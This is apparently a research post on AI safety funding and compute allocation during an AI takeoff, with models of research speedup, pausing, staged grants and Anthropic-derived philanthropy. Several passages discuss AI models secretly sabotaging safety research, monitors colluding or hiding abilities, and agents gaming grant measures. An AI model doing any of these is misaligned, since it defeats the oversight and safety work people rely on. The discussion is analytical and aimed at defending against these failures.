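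Short windows have another problem that the percentages don't show. Learning to use a new model takes calendar time, whether the model stays useful for a year or for three months. If teams lose only the first three months of each stage, they gain 8.3 extra years of research with one-year stages, 2.8 with six-month stages, and none with three-month stages. Halving the window from a year to six months therefore removes two thirds of the extra research.

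Greenblatt's numbers also cover only labor. With the labor exponent of 0.8 from the earlier safety-team example, tripling labor makes research 2.4 times as fast, and ten times the labor makes it 6.3 times as fast. This lowers the central estimate from 5.5 extra years to about 3.4, which is still a lot for a young field but much less than a funder might expect from models that do a day's work in minutes.

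In an interview recorded in October 2025, Cotra suggested a similar or shorter window: she thought a year or less might separate AI that automates AI research from superintelligence that nobody can control. During that time, companies would have to redirect huge amounts of AI labor from making AI smarter to alignment research, defense against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, and improving collective decisions. She noted that the companies planned to use AI for such work, but none had committed to a specific share of its AI labor.

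If Cotra's later estimate of a tenfold labor uplift at Anthropic is right, the tenfold stage may have begun there, at least for capability research. Raising safety's share of Anthropic's research compute from 6 percent, its level in July, to 50 percent would multiply the compute for safety by about eight, even if the models did not improve. A foundation cannot use its savings to force that change, but people it funded earlier might persuade a company to make it or be ready to use the extra labor.

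### How a funder can miss it

Funders may be unable to buy access to the best models. AI companies use new models internally before release, and some may never go on sale. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that companies run AI with roughly 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users have. METR's data also show that internal models are ahead of public ones. According to Mowshowitz, including Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

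This gap may be growing. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. If outside researchers in Greenblatt's example got every model six months late, but the window closed for everyone at the same time, they would have a year at threefold speed but only six months at tenfold speed. Their gain would fall from 5.5 extra years to 3.3. A foundation that saves money for the window therefore also needs an agreement on early access.

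Slow adoption can waste the window even when access is good. The proposal for increasingly large grants to automate safety research puts the largest grant in the third round, which starts two years after the first if each round lasts a year. On Cotra's estimate, a funder who waits for the window to open before making the first grant would still be waiting for its results when the window closes. Starting the small rounds early avoids this and costs little.

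Developers also need time to use the results. If a company needs three months to test a new safety method and build it into training, findings from the last quarter of a one-year window come too late for the system that matters. More than a quarter of the value is lost, because AI researchers are fastest in the last months. Research that improves a monitor may avoid this problem, since a company can replace a monitor after training the model.

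The third danger is that the models may secretly sabotage safety research. About five of Greenblatt's six extra years come from the tenfold models, so developers have to be confident that these models will not do this, and Greenblatt doubted that developers could be. For AI that outperforms top experts, he thought there was perhaps a 15 percent chance that the evidence would be favorable enough to lower the probability of scheming to about 3 percent. He thought the probability of scheming was unlikely to be even four times lower for the tenfold models.

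If developers refuse to use the models that speed up research tenfold for safety work, Greenblatt's total drops to one extra year. If they use them under safeguards that cut the speedup to fivefold, the total is three extra years. Safeguards would slow research least where results are easy to check, such as a proof or a training method with a good test, and most in conceptual research, where a subtle, deliberate flaw could pass for an honest mistake. Early spending on ways to supervise untrusted models could therefore make more of the window usable.

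### Whether slower development helps

Slowing AI development seems like a way to get more time. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued.

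The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that includes Lifland and Kokotajlo, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. An effect this small is plausible because Anthropic can keep improving its algorithms on smaller runs during the delay, and its competitors don't have to stop at all.

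A delay also lengthens the window only if it moves the closing date more than the opening date. If developers pause everything for six weeks before AI can do much safety research, the window opens and closes six weeks later but lasts just as long. People gain six weeks of work at human speed. A pause during the tenfold stage adds far more research if safety work continues. Even if half the added speed is lost, each day produces 5.5 days' worth of research at human speed, so postponing dangerous systems by six weeks would add 33 weeks' worth. Postponing them by two to three days would add only about 11 to 17 days' worth.

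Greenblatt argues that even a careful company has a reason not to pause for long on its own, because it would lose its place at the frontier and with it the chance to use powerful models to reduce the risks from less careful developers. This objection is stronger against a pause of several years than against one of six weeks. A law that binds every developer would largely avoid this problem, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, notes that Amodei's essay also proposes what such a law should contain.

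The estimate of two to three days also doesn't account for the purpose Amodei gave for the delay. Six weeks of work on alignment and security may make Anthropic's next model safer, even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without the delay. That benefit depends on how well the company uses the time.

Developers can also change who uses a new model first. Wehner suggested giving safety researchers a new model for a month before anyone uses it for capability research. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a 14-day lead corresponds to a time horizon about 9 percent longer, and a one-month lead to one about 21 percent longer. Neither lead would make up for a large disadvantage in feedback, but safety researchers could use the time to adapt their tools to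 the new model, which would shorten the delays that make a brief window such a problem.

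## Dividing a company's compute during takeoff

An AI company cannot store compute for later, so it must decide when to give safety research the largest share. Gan studies this decision in a model where compute is the only input to research. The model covers takeoff, the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly all mental work.

### Compute, capability and hazard

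Of the company's compute K, capability research gets the share x, safety research s and customers i. Capability F rises from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end, at the rate

dF/dt = g(F)·√(x·K)

where g(F) is the research productivity of the company's best model. Compute doubles every six months, and the final model does research ten times as fast as the first one on the same machines. A company that halves its research share finishes only 4.1 months late, because its compute keeps growing. Without that growth, the delay would be 7.5 months.

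Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge S at the rate

dS/dt = q·[½ + ½·√(s/0.05)]

where q is the productivity of safety research. At the usual safety share of 5 percent, half of the learning needs no dedicated compute. The company might get it by studying models it has already deployed, for example. The other half has diminishing returns, so doubling safety compute speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Existing knowledge neither helps nor hinders further learning, as when φ = 0 in the idea production function.

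The monthly hazard of a catastrophe is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F)·dF/dt]·e^(−S)

The term h(F) is the danger of having a model of capability F in use for another month. The term with k(F) is the danger of each advance to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Slower development increases the first danger, because the company spends more months at each level, but leaves the total danger from advances unchanged. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers in the same proportion for every later model. With the baseline value of q, one month of research at the usual share removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

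In the baseline, capability research gets 50 percent of compute, safety research 5 percent and customers 45 percent. Takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control. Three quarters of the hazard falls in the upper half of the capability range, which the company crosses in the last three months.

The 18 months and the 75 percent come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offers them "for the sake of example". In the same example, the AI Futures Project guessed that a system of independent risk assessments could lower the risk to around 40 percent. Gan treats this drop as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and sets q to match. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, so the model's risk figures show what these guesses imply and are not forecasts.

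### Why safety compute comes early

Suppose a regulator lets the company cut up to 11.5 percent of the services customers would otherwise get during the takeoff period. The company can then move compute from customers to safety research without delaying any new capability. The table shows the best schedules that Gan found.

| Schedule | Safety share of compute | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
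| Full speed | 5% throughout | 75% |
| Constant share | 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| One change | 25.8% until month 12, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | over a third at first, 5% from month 15 | 51.0% |

Nearly tripling the safety share cuts the risk by 17 percentage points, and better timing cuts it by almost 7 more with the same loss to customers. The schedule with one change uses about 5 percent less safety compute in total than the constant schedule. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the twelve-stage schedule lowers it to 14 percent.

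In these schedules, safety work comes early mainly in terms of capability. In calendar time, the safety share stays high for 12 to 15 of the 18 months. Nearly everything the company learns during that time protects it in the last three months, when most of the danger comes.

On the best schedule, the logarithm of s/i, the ratio of safety compute to customer compute, changes each month by

2·(growth rate of q) − 2·hazard/A − G + 2r − μ·dF/dt

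where A is the hazard still to come, G is the growth rate of compute, r is the discount rate, and μ measures how much better the service gets as capability rises. The ratio falls for two reasons. Knowledge that arrives late has less hazard left to reduce. And a given share of compute is worth more to customers later, when the company has more machines and better models. Discounting pushes the other way, but only slightly. Compute growth alone, after discounting, lowers the ratio by 10 percent a month.

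The first term could reverse the order, because safety research may become more productive as models improve. In the baseline, better models make capability research ten times as fast but don't help safety research. Gan shows that the ratio would not rise at any date even if q tripled over the takeoff period. Putting a tenfold rise in q into the formula, with hazard following its full-speed course, does not reverse the order either.

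A second assumption, which matters more, is that the company learns as much from a 5 percent share of its compute in the first month as in the last, when that share consists of eight times as many machines. If the company rents or runs AI researchers on those machines, it should learn more from eight times as many. If the part of learning that uses compute grows with the square root of the amount, the term for compute growth disappears and the ratio falls more slowly. If q also rises tenfold, the ratio rises until about month 15 in the same calculation. Gan's order therefore depends on safety research gaining much less from automation than capability research does.

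### Why growth models put safety later

Economists who study growth over decades tend to find the opposite order. In Charles Jones's 2016 model, society divides research between ideas that raise consumption and ideas that save lives. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's, it divides scientists between consumption and safety technology. In both, society moves resources toward safety as it gets richer, provided that extra consumption loses value fast enough. Someone who is ten times richer gets much less from another dollar of consumption but has just as much reason to stay alive. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls this shift a "pivot to safety".

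In *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), wealth has the same effect, so faster technological development can lower total risk by bringing the safer period forward. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that this can fail if people don't coordinate, or if an AI system's values become fixed before anyone realizes how large the risk is.

The answers differ partly because the models measure the value of what people give up differently. Gan measures the value of customer services by the square root of their quantity. When compute grows fourfold in a year, customers therefore lose twice as much value as before if 1 percent of the machines are taken from them. The loss would stay the same if value were the logarithm of quantity, and it would shrink if value leveled off even faster, as the value of consumption does in the growth models. A shrinking loss would favor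 taking the machines later.

Gan cites estimates that a 1 percent rise in price lowers the use of language models by slightly more than 1 percent in the short run, which is some evidence that the value of compute is close to logarithmic. Compute growth would then be little reason to spend either early or late.

The models also differ on when the danger ends. The growth models have no fixed end date, so safety technology that arrives late still protects many future years. In Gan's baseline, all danger ends with the takeoff period, so knowledge gained in the last week is nearly useless. If danger continues afterwards, the safety ratio falls more slowly, but it still falls as long as q stays constant. The growth models are a poor guide to an 18-month period because society has little time to get richer and change its priorities.

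### Customers or capability research

The company could also take safety compute from capability research. In the schedule with a constant safety share, a percentage point taken from capability research removes 25 percent more hazard than a point taken from customers. Taking the point from capability research delays the end of the takeoff period by about three days, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new model arrives, but customers also get better models later.

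The better source of compute for extra safety research depends on how many of the machines that capability research no longer needs can serve customers as soon as takeoff ends. If all of them can, the customers' share of compute rises from 45 to 95 percent. Delaying the end of takeoff then loses the company a lot, so the compute should come from customers. If none of them can, the customers' share stays at 45 percent, a delay loses little, and capability research should give up compute too. The break-even share is 63.5 percent.

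That threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. A company that already spends most of its compute on capability research loses less time from each percentage point it gives up. Once the research share exceeds 64 percent, the company should take some compute from capability research, whatever happens to the machines later. According to financial accounts that Gan cites, at most 27 percent of Anthropic's spending on compute in the first half of 2026 was for paying customers. The remaining 73 percent or more includes free users and internal use, so the research share may be below 64 percent. The evidence on how customers value services also favors taking compute from capability research, by a wide margin if the value of those services is close to logarithmic.

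In the baseline, timing matters more than the source of the compute, and allowing cuts to capability research lowers the risk by at most another 0.9 points. Allowing those cuts lowers the risk by 8.5 points when the research share is 65 percent and there is no use for the freed machines.

A regulator may have to set these shares before knowing how productive safety research is. Gan compared fixed shares across 13 versions of the model. At the 11.5 percent budget, the best rule chosen in advance came within 0.15 points of the best choice an informed regulator could make in every version where safety research did not also speed up capabilities. In versions where it did, the gap reached 5.9 points if all the freed machines could serve customers. The regulator would therefore benefit most from learning which safety projects also make models more capable.

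### Learning first, then repeating the path

A regulator who wants to guarantee a level of safety needs to know more about productivity. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers two promises: that the monthly hazard across three leading companies will stay below 4.9 percent, and that no new capability will arrive more than 12 months late. The deadline represents the time a foreign rival would need to catch up.

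Gan proposes a policy called "learn-then-replay". The company first puts all its compute into safety research while capability stands still. It then repeats the development path it would have followed at full speed. This is possible because its stock of compute has grown during the wait. If τ is the number of months spent learning and u is the number of months since development resumed, then

0.5 · 2^(−τ/6) · K(τ + u) = 0.5 · K(u)

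The right side is the research compute the company would have used u months into the original path. The left side is the same amount, taken as a smaller share of a larger stock. After a year the stock is four times as large, so the company can repeat the path with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50 percent, leaving 87.5 percent for safety research.

The company also has to stick to the smaller share. If it went back to 50 percent after the learning year, it would advance twice as fast as on the original path and have less time to learn before each new model.

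Whether the company can keep both promises depends on q. Without any safety knowledge, just having the final model in use would carry a hazard about 57 times the ceiling, so the company has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. At the baseline q, with all compute going to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus 12. If q is below 57% of its baseline value (17.2/30), the company cannot keep both promises on any schedule.

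Learn-then-replay needs a somewhat higher q, at least 0.69 times the baseline value, mainly because it also has to reduce the danger from each advance. At 0.69, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent. Customers get nothing until month 30, so they lose all the value of their services over the first two years and 13 percent of it over five years. The model doesn't include revenue, so it doesn't cover how a company without customers would pay for its machines.

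If the regulator can be sure that q is at least its baseline value, a milder version is enough. The company learns for 7.5 months, then gives 21 percent of compute to capability research, 40 percent to safety research and 39 percent to customers. Customers lose 4.1 percent of services over five years, but they still lose about half of the value in the first two years. The risk is again 8 percent. Better evidence about the productivity of safety research would therefore be very valuable to both customers and the regulator.

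Doing safety research first is not always best, because later models may make the research more productive and early findings may not apply to them. Gan tested a 12-month pause in which safety research gets the compute that capability research was using and customers keep their 45 percent share. In every case, the risk without a pause is 75 percent.

| Productivity of safety research at the end (start = 1) | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk if it starts in the best month |
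|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| 3 | 100% | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| 1 | 50% | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| 3 | 50% | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting until month 9 is better only if research gets more productive and early knowledge also loses half its value. Even then, starting immediately is only about three points worse, so a company that does not know which row of the table applies should start early. However, the table only covers productivity gains up to threefold, and a larger gain would favor waiting more strongly.

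The AI Futures Project argues that slowing down is most valuable late in takeoff, because AI systems are then smart enough to help with alignment and governance. In Gan's baseline, by contrast, each month of pause is worth less than the one before, and with the usual 5 percent safety share, a pause after month 15.9 raises the risk. By then the company is already using a dangerous model, and little future hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. The two views differ mainly on how much better safety research will be late in takeoff. Experiments with successive models could help measure this.

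Slowing down can also increase the risk if safety research achieves nothing. In that case, Gan's model shows that cutting the research share to 7.7 percent, which uses up the full year of delay, raises the risk by 5.4 points because each dangerous model stays in use for longer.

### Rivals and the price of compute

Gan models a company that follows the regulator's rules and has no rival that reacts to it. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study companies that race each other. Each one buys compute and splits it between performance, which helps it win, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. The equations are

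performance = B·X_p^β

safety = A·X_s^α · performance^(−θ)

where X_p and X_s are the compute used for each purpose, and safety is the odds that the company does not cause a disaster. The exponents α and β are the returns to compute, and θ expresses how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

If the companies are identical, a higher price of compute makes everyone safer only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and cheaper compute leads a company to double the amount it uses for both safety and performance. The odds of avoiding a disaster fall by 16 percent if θ is 1.5, because the extra performance adds more risk than the extra safety work removes, but rise by 19 percent if θ is 0.5.

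This complicates the case for saving money until compute is cheaper. When compute is cheaper, the same money buys more safety research, but if θ is high, the race also becomes more dangerous. A fall in price may therefore raise the waiting rule's hazard of missing the automation window.

Subsidizing compute for one careful company doesn't reliably help. Jensen and colleagues find that a very large subsidy works because rivals can no longer compete, so the company can be careful without falling behind. A moderate subsidy to a slightly more careful company often makes things worse, because its rivals take less care in order to keep up. Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that changing prices alone is not very promising and that discounts for companies that pass a safety audit would probably work better.

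Jensen and colleagues checked these results numerically for many parameter values but did not prove them. Each company in their model chooses only once, so the model can't show whether a subsidy should come early or late in takeoff.

### If people limit the learning

None of these models includes human researchers. In Gan's equation for safety knowledge, a company that moves all its compute into safety research can learn 2.74 times as fast as usual from the first day. In practice, the company may learn more slowly than that if people still have to choose the problems, build the tests and judge results that have no score.

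If the company's staff can check at most one and a half times the usual flow of research, reducing the final model's hazard to the ceiling would take 31 months instead of 17. The deadline allows only 30 months, so no schedule could meet both the ceiling and the deadline, even with q at its baseline value.

The best schedule also changes. The company should give safety research as much compute each month as people can make use of, and leave the rest to customers. Putting a third of all compute into safety research at the start is wasteful if a tenth is enough to keep the reviewers busy. Too little compute in any month leaves reviewers without enough to do, and that time can't be recovered later.

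Calendar time also becomes more valuable, which strengthens the case for slowing capability research. Gan's model has a similar effect, through the part of learning that needs no dedicated compute. When that part grows from half to three quarters of usual learning, the break-even share for customers rises from 63.5 to 75 percent. At nine tenths, it reaches 116 percent, so the compute for safety should come from capability research no matter how much customers can use later, because extra compute then adds little to learning, while a slower pace gives people more months to think.

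Much of the useful spending on reviewer training and time-saving tools for reviewers would then have to happen before the takeoff period begins. Someone who joins in the first month may need most of the 18 months to learn to judge safety research well.

If AI systems learn to judge safety research reliably partway through takeoff, the limit disappears. The company would then have reason to hold back compute at first and raise the safety share sharply at that point. On the full-speed path, 94 percent of the hazard is still ahead at month 9, so a company that waits until then for such systems gives up little protection. By month 17, less than half of the hazard is left, and the company has only one month to use the systems.

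## What money can buy now and what others will fund later

A funder can also spend money today to make AI labor more productive later. As in the two-period model, the best purchase depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between people and AI labor. Human capacity is worth more if the two are complements, and better AI labor is worth more if they are substitutes.

### What to buy before AI labor gets cheap

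| Purchase | Effect on later research | Most useful when |
|---|---|---|
| Training researchers and reviewers | More human judgment | People and AI are complements |
| Tests that agents can work against | Less human checking of each result | People and AI are complements because people have to check the work |
| Research software | More useful work from each hour of AI labor | People and AI are substitutes |
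| Early access to new models | Better AI labor sooner | People and AI are substitutes |
| Compute for experiments | More trials of the ideas that AI produces | Research labor and experiments are complements |

Tests are unusual because they can change σ. In the earlier example, an hour of an agent's work cost $4 and checking it cost $25, so a hundredfold fall in the price of AI labor lowered the $29 total by only 14 percent. A test that replaces nine tenths of the checking lowers the total to $6.50, and the same fall in price would then lower it by another 61 percent. Paying for the test now thus strengthens the case for saving money to buy AI labor later.

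Buying chips early is usually a poor idea. If the price of compute halves in 18 months, a funder who buys chips today but doesn't use them until then pays twice as much as necessary. A contract that guarantees later access to machines or models avoids this.

### Hobbhahn's case for starting at once

Marius Hobbhahn argues in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025) that safety researchers should already be using AI wherever it can help. He distinguishes pipeline automation, in which AI carries out a process that people designed, from research automation, in which AI also chooses what to study and how. In interpretability, for example, researchers break a model's internal activity into parts called features. A language model can then label thousands of features by looking at the inputs that activate each one, which is pipeline automation. If AI invented a better way to find features,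 that would be research automation.

In 2025 Hobbhahn thought AI was ready for many pipelines but probably not for research. Anthropic's agents have since done research, though only on problems where a computer could score every attempt.

He expects pipelines to automate more of the work in stages. Language models have written simple question-and-answer tests of other models' behavior since 2022. The next step is for them to build complex environments in which an agent could misbehave. Later, agents could maintain a million such scenarios continuously while people decide which threats to test for, and eventually the agents could make that decision too.

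Ideally, a team could plug a new model into a pipeline on the day it comes out. For a model that will monitor other AI systems, the team would prepare tests of whether it colludes with them, hides its abilities or is badly misaligned. It would also prepare work for the model, such as automated attacks that expose weaknesses in a monitor. This preparation matters more the faster AI improves. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, a team that needs three months to adapt to each model will always be using one with a time horizon a little over half as long as the newest model's.

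Some preparation takes a long time however much AI labor is available. Improving physical security can take months or years, and so can changing how an organization behaves. If a safety method needs a large training run, a company must agree to provide the compute, probably when every other team also wants compute.

Hobbhahn expects later AI systems to make almost all of this preparation obsolete. He wants a head start of months or years, so that each system can help make the next one safe. A funder should therefore judge most pipelines by what they will produce in the next year or so, and expect lasting value mainly from good tests, access agreements and people who know how the pipelines fail.

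His suggestion that researchers write detailed project proposals for AI to carry out later is harder to assess. Human ideas did not help the agents in Anthropic's August experiment, but the problems they worked on already had a large literature, so good proposals might still help in a newer field.

### Grants that grow with the evidence

Hobbhahn asks which safety method could turn $1 billion of compute into a predictable gain in safety. The staged grants he proposes are a way to look for such a method.

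| Grant | Salaries and overhead | Compute | Evidence that releases the next grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $2 million | $3 million | A plot showing that more spending yields more safety |
| $14 million | $4 million | $10 million | For example, four more points on the plot with little or no fall in returns |
| $108 million | $8 million | $100 million | Possibly $1 billion if returns still hold |

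The funder and the team agree in advance on how to measure safety. One possible measure is the number of distinct, clearly misaligned features that an automated tool finds in a model, as long as a human expert would agree with the tool. The team has to publish its methods. Hobbhahn wants funders to announce the program because people who could run such a project have other good options and don't expect anyone to consider a grant this large. He also thinks the third grant could follow the second within months.

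Compute costs 1.5 times as much as staff in the first grant and 12.5 times as much in the third. Whether this shift toward compute works depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the team and its compute. The next table applies the CES function, assuming that prices stay the same and that the first grant has the best mix.

| Grant | Money | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
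| First | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Third | 21.6 | 8.5 | 18 |

The second grant produces almost the same result in both cases, so a team could pass that stage easily and still get less than half the expected result from the third grant. A better condition would be for the team to use ten times as much compute for a few weeks without hiring anyone. If people are the bottleneck, the returns should fall visibly.

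One objection is that teams will game the measure. Hobbhahn replies that funders should look for measures that are harder to game, and that repeated failure would be useful evidence against a program. This is a good answer if someone notices the gaming in time. A funder who discovers it before the third grant has lost at most $19 million of the planned $127 million, and has learned something about which measures fail.

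Funding in stages works less well when nobody notices that a measure is being gamed, because a gamed measure can produce a very smooth plot. Suppose 20 teams receive the first grant. Two have a method that scales, and four have a measure that their agents can game. If checks catch half of the gamed measures, two of the four teams that reach the third grant will have made nothing safer. If checks catch nine in ten, that share falls to about one in six. When each third grant is worth $108 million, it makes sense to spend several million dollars on tests that the teams never see and on outside experts who try to break the results.

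Hobbhahn considers monitoring one of the best candidates because researchers can set up a contest in which one AI system attacks and another defends. A monitor that works only against old attacks will do badly when the attacker improves. Apollo Research, where he works, is building a monitoring product and could benefit from such grants, but the argument for a contest doesn't depend on who receives the money. He is much less sure how to automate conceptual research and expects many early grants for it to fail. He still wants people to try, while watching for results that would speed up capabilities more than safety.

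### Doubts about compute-heavy experiments

Michael Dickens, whose models of giving appeared earlier, would give very little additional philanthropic money to experiments that need a lot of compute. He points out that AI companies already run many of these experiments, and he doesn't expect the experiments to solve the main problem. He worries about a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly become far more general while the training that made it behave well stops working. Experiments on earlier models might then reveal little about that system.

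Dickens was replying to someone who worried that researchers could spend $50,000 on compute with much less scrutiny than a new salary would get. Another reply was that if a project is worth a researcher's time, using $10,000 of compute is very unlikely to make it a bad idea. That seems right for small experiments, since $10,000 pays for about a week of a researcher who costs $500,000 a year. The same argument doesn't justify a grant that includes $100 million for compute, because that money would pay for 200 such researchers for a year.

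Dickens's objection that companies already do this work is strongest for methods that make products more reliable, because companies have a commercial reason to develop those, and weaker for tests that might show a company's own model to be unsafe. His doubt about whether experiments can help at all matters more, because if he is right, the experiments would not be worth buying even after AI labor makes them cheaper, and a funder should pay for conceptual or political work instead. If a sudden change is unlikely, or if experiments can help researchers predict one, Hobbhahn's grants are a reasonable bet as long as the early stages stay small.

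### When later funding is plentiful

In an online debate about the urgency of AI risk, a skeptic made an early version of the argument for saving. The skeptic held that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources devoted to it, and much less on how long people work on it. If people will know more later, and can trade today's resources for many more in the future, it is tempting to wait for clearer signs of danger. The skeptic also thought AGI was not remotely close, and would have bet against a 15 percent chance that human labor would be obsolete within ten years.

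The main reply treated researchers and funders separately. A researcher who doesn't work on AI safety today does not increase the number of researchers available later. A funder can save, but the saved money would add little, because once the danger is obvious many other people will give too, and turning money into qualified researchers will be as hard as it is today. Someone else argued that early funders should concentrate on scenarios in which AI improves suddenly, because more reluctant funders would have time to deal with the slower ones.

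AI labor weakens part of this reply, since a funder may soon be able to buy research without hiring many people. The point about other funders still holds and may become stronger, because the AI advances that make research cheap also make the founders and employees of AI companies rich.

Suppose the value of a year's research in the whole field is

V = v·ln(B)

where B is the field's funding that year and v is how much good the research does at a given level of funding. One more dollar then adds v/B. If yearly funding grows from $1 billion to $5 billion, that dollar adds only a fifth as much as before, so a saved dollar must buy five times as much research as a dollar does today just to break even.

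This changes the result of the waiting rule. If v doubles every year and funding takes two years to grow, v quadruples over that time. A 5 percent annual investment return raises the gain from saving to 4.4 times, and dividing by five leaves 0.88. Because this is less than 1, the funder should spend now, even if the automation window is certain to stay open.

The break-even factor of five is also the favorable case for waiting, because it assumes that cheaper AI labor raises the value of every project in proportion. But cheaper labor lets other funders do more research too, so if returns diminish with the amount of research, the best projects run out sooner. With Cook and Corlouer's exponent of 0.3, the price of research has to fall 43-fold to make up for a fivefold rise in funding. If value is the logarithm of the amount of research, no fall in price is enough.

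Later donations reduce the value of a funder's savings only if they compete for the same projects. Coefficient Giving has estimated that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as its own marginal grants in AI safety, because it is not well placed to fund them itself. For instance, the private foundation that provides most of its money cannot pay for political campaigns. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, METR does not accept money from AI companies or their executives. Money saved for work like this will lose less value when AI companies' founders and staff start to give.

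Plentiful later funding also makes some early purchases more valuable. A tool that makes all research in a field 2 percent more productive is worth about $20 million a year if the field spends $1 billion a year, and $100 million if it spends $5 billion. A funder who expects others to pay for most of the later AI labor therefore has more reason to pay now for the tests and training that will help them use that labor well.

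### Anthropic's public offering

Much of the expected money comes from Anthropic. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each in November 2026, raising $81.3 billion. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at that price. According to the company's filing, the pledges are voluntary and revocable. Sataua (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that the timing and recipients are still uncertain.

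About half of the staff also take part in a donation program where the company adds one or three shares for each share they pledge. Canelakes quotes an estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would bring roughly $53 billion in matching shares at a share price of $95. Anthropic has also put shares into its own Public Benefit Fund. Those shares were worth about $74 billion in late November, but Anthropic has not announced when the fund will start giving.

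Most of this money isn't available yet. Most shareholders have to wait up to 180 days after the offering, until mid-May 2027, to sell their shares, and the founders have to wait up to a year to sell some of theirs. The restrictions on both groups could end earlier, after certain quarterly results.

These dates matter because some forecasters expect AI to outperform the best human researchers in 2027. A funder with cash has several months in which few of the new donors can compete to fund projects. Transformer reports that Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity organization SecureBio, argued before the offering that a donor's dollars are worth more now if a lot of money will reach the same charities next year.

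Nobody knows how much of the money will go to AI safety. *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) links the pledge to the founders' concern about inequality. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) uses the effects of AI on workers as its example of what the new fund might address. If the founders gave a fifth of the $112 billion to AI safety over five years, they would add about $4.5 billion a year. That would raise total annual funding to 3.4 times the $1.85 billion that thirteen funders expected to give in 2026. If the founders gave 5 percent over ten years, the total would be only 1.3 times that amount, and the case against saving would be much weaker.

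Donors may also take a long time to give. Many use donor-advised funds, accounts in which money counts as a charitable gift immediately but can stay for years before reaching a charity. David Callahan, editor of the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give little at first because they are busy and need time to choose.

### Can the field use the money?

Even willing donors need people to find and assess projects. In late 2025, Coefficient Giving had three grant investigators for technical AI safety, who evaluated more than $140 million in grants that year. At that rate, evaluating another $4 billion a year would take about 86 investigators. One estimate put the number of serious evaluators in the whole field at 30 to 60. Kumar Garg, the president of Renaissance Philanthropy, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard" (*Anthropic's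 record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, ABC News, 2026).

The organizations would also have to grow. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, describes Redwood Research as running on a $36 million grant. Spending $4 billion would take about 111 grants of that size.

Some evidence suggests that more evaluators would help. Between 2024 and 2025, Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled in size and its grants grew from $40 million to $140 million, with about the same estimated impact per dollar. Under the logarithmic formula, that much growth across a whole field would have cut the value of the last dollar by more than two thirds. The team had apparently lacked time to find good projects, rather than good projects to fund. The comparison relies on the funder's own estimate of its impact, but it suggests that paying to train grantmakers now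 could increase the impact of later funding.

Funders could spend large sums with fewer grant decisions by funding large automated projects. Forty compute grants of $100 million each would use $4 billion, if the field could find forty safety methods that work at that scale. It hasn't found them yet, which is a good reason to start Hobbhahn's small first grants before the new donors can sell their shares.

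Organizations should be careful about expanding based on pledges alone. Some nonprofits were relying on grants promised by Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation when his exchange collapsed in 2022. Anthropic has real revenue, and Kaufman doubts that anyone could claw back donations made from its shares, but the founders could still change their minds about donating, or the shares could lose most of their value.

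### Keeping savings in AI shares

For a funder who decides to save, shares in AI companies are attractive because they may rise when AI improves quickly, which is when the funder most wants to buy research. If progress stalls, the funder has less money but may also need it less.

Other funders weaken this argument. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that several major funders depend heavily on the value of AI companies, and asks how likely the leading companies are to lose about 80 percent of their value within two years. One commenter reported an AI model's estimate of 10 percent but would have guessed higher.

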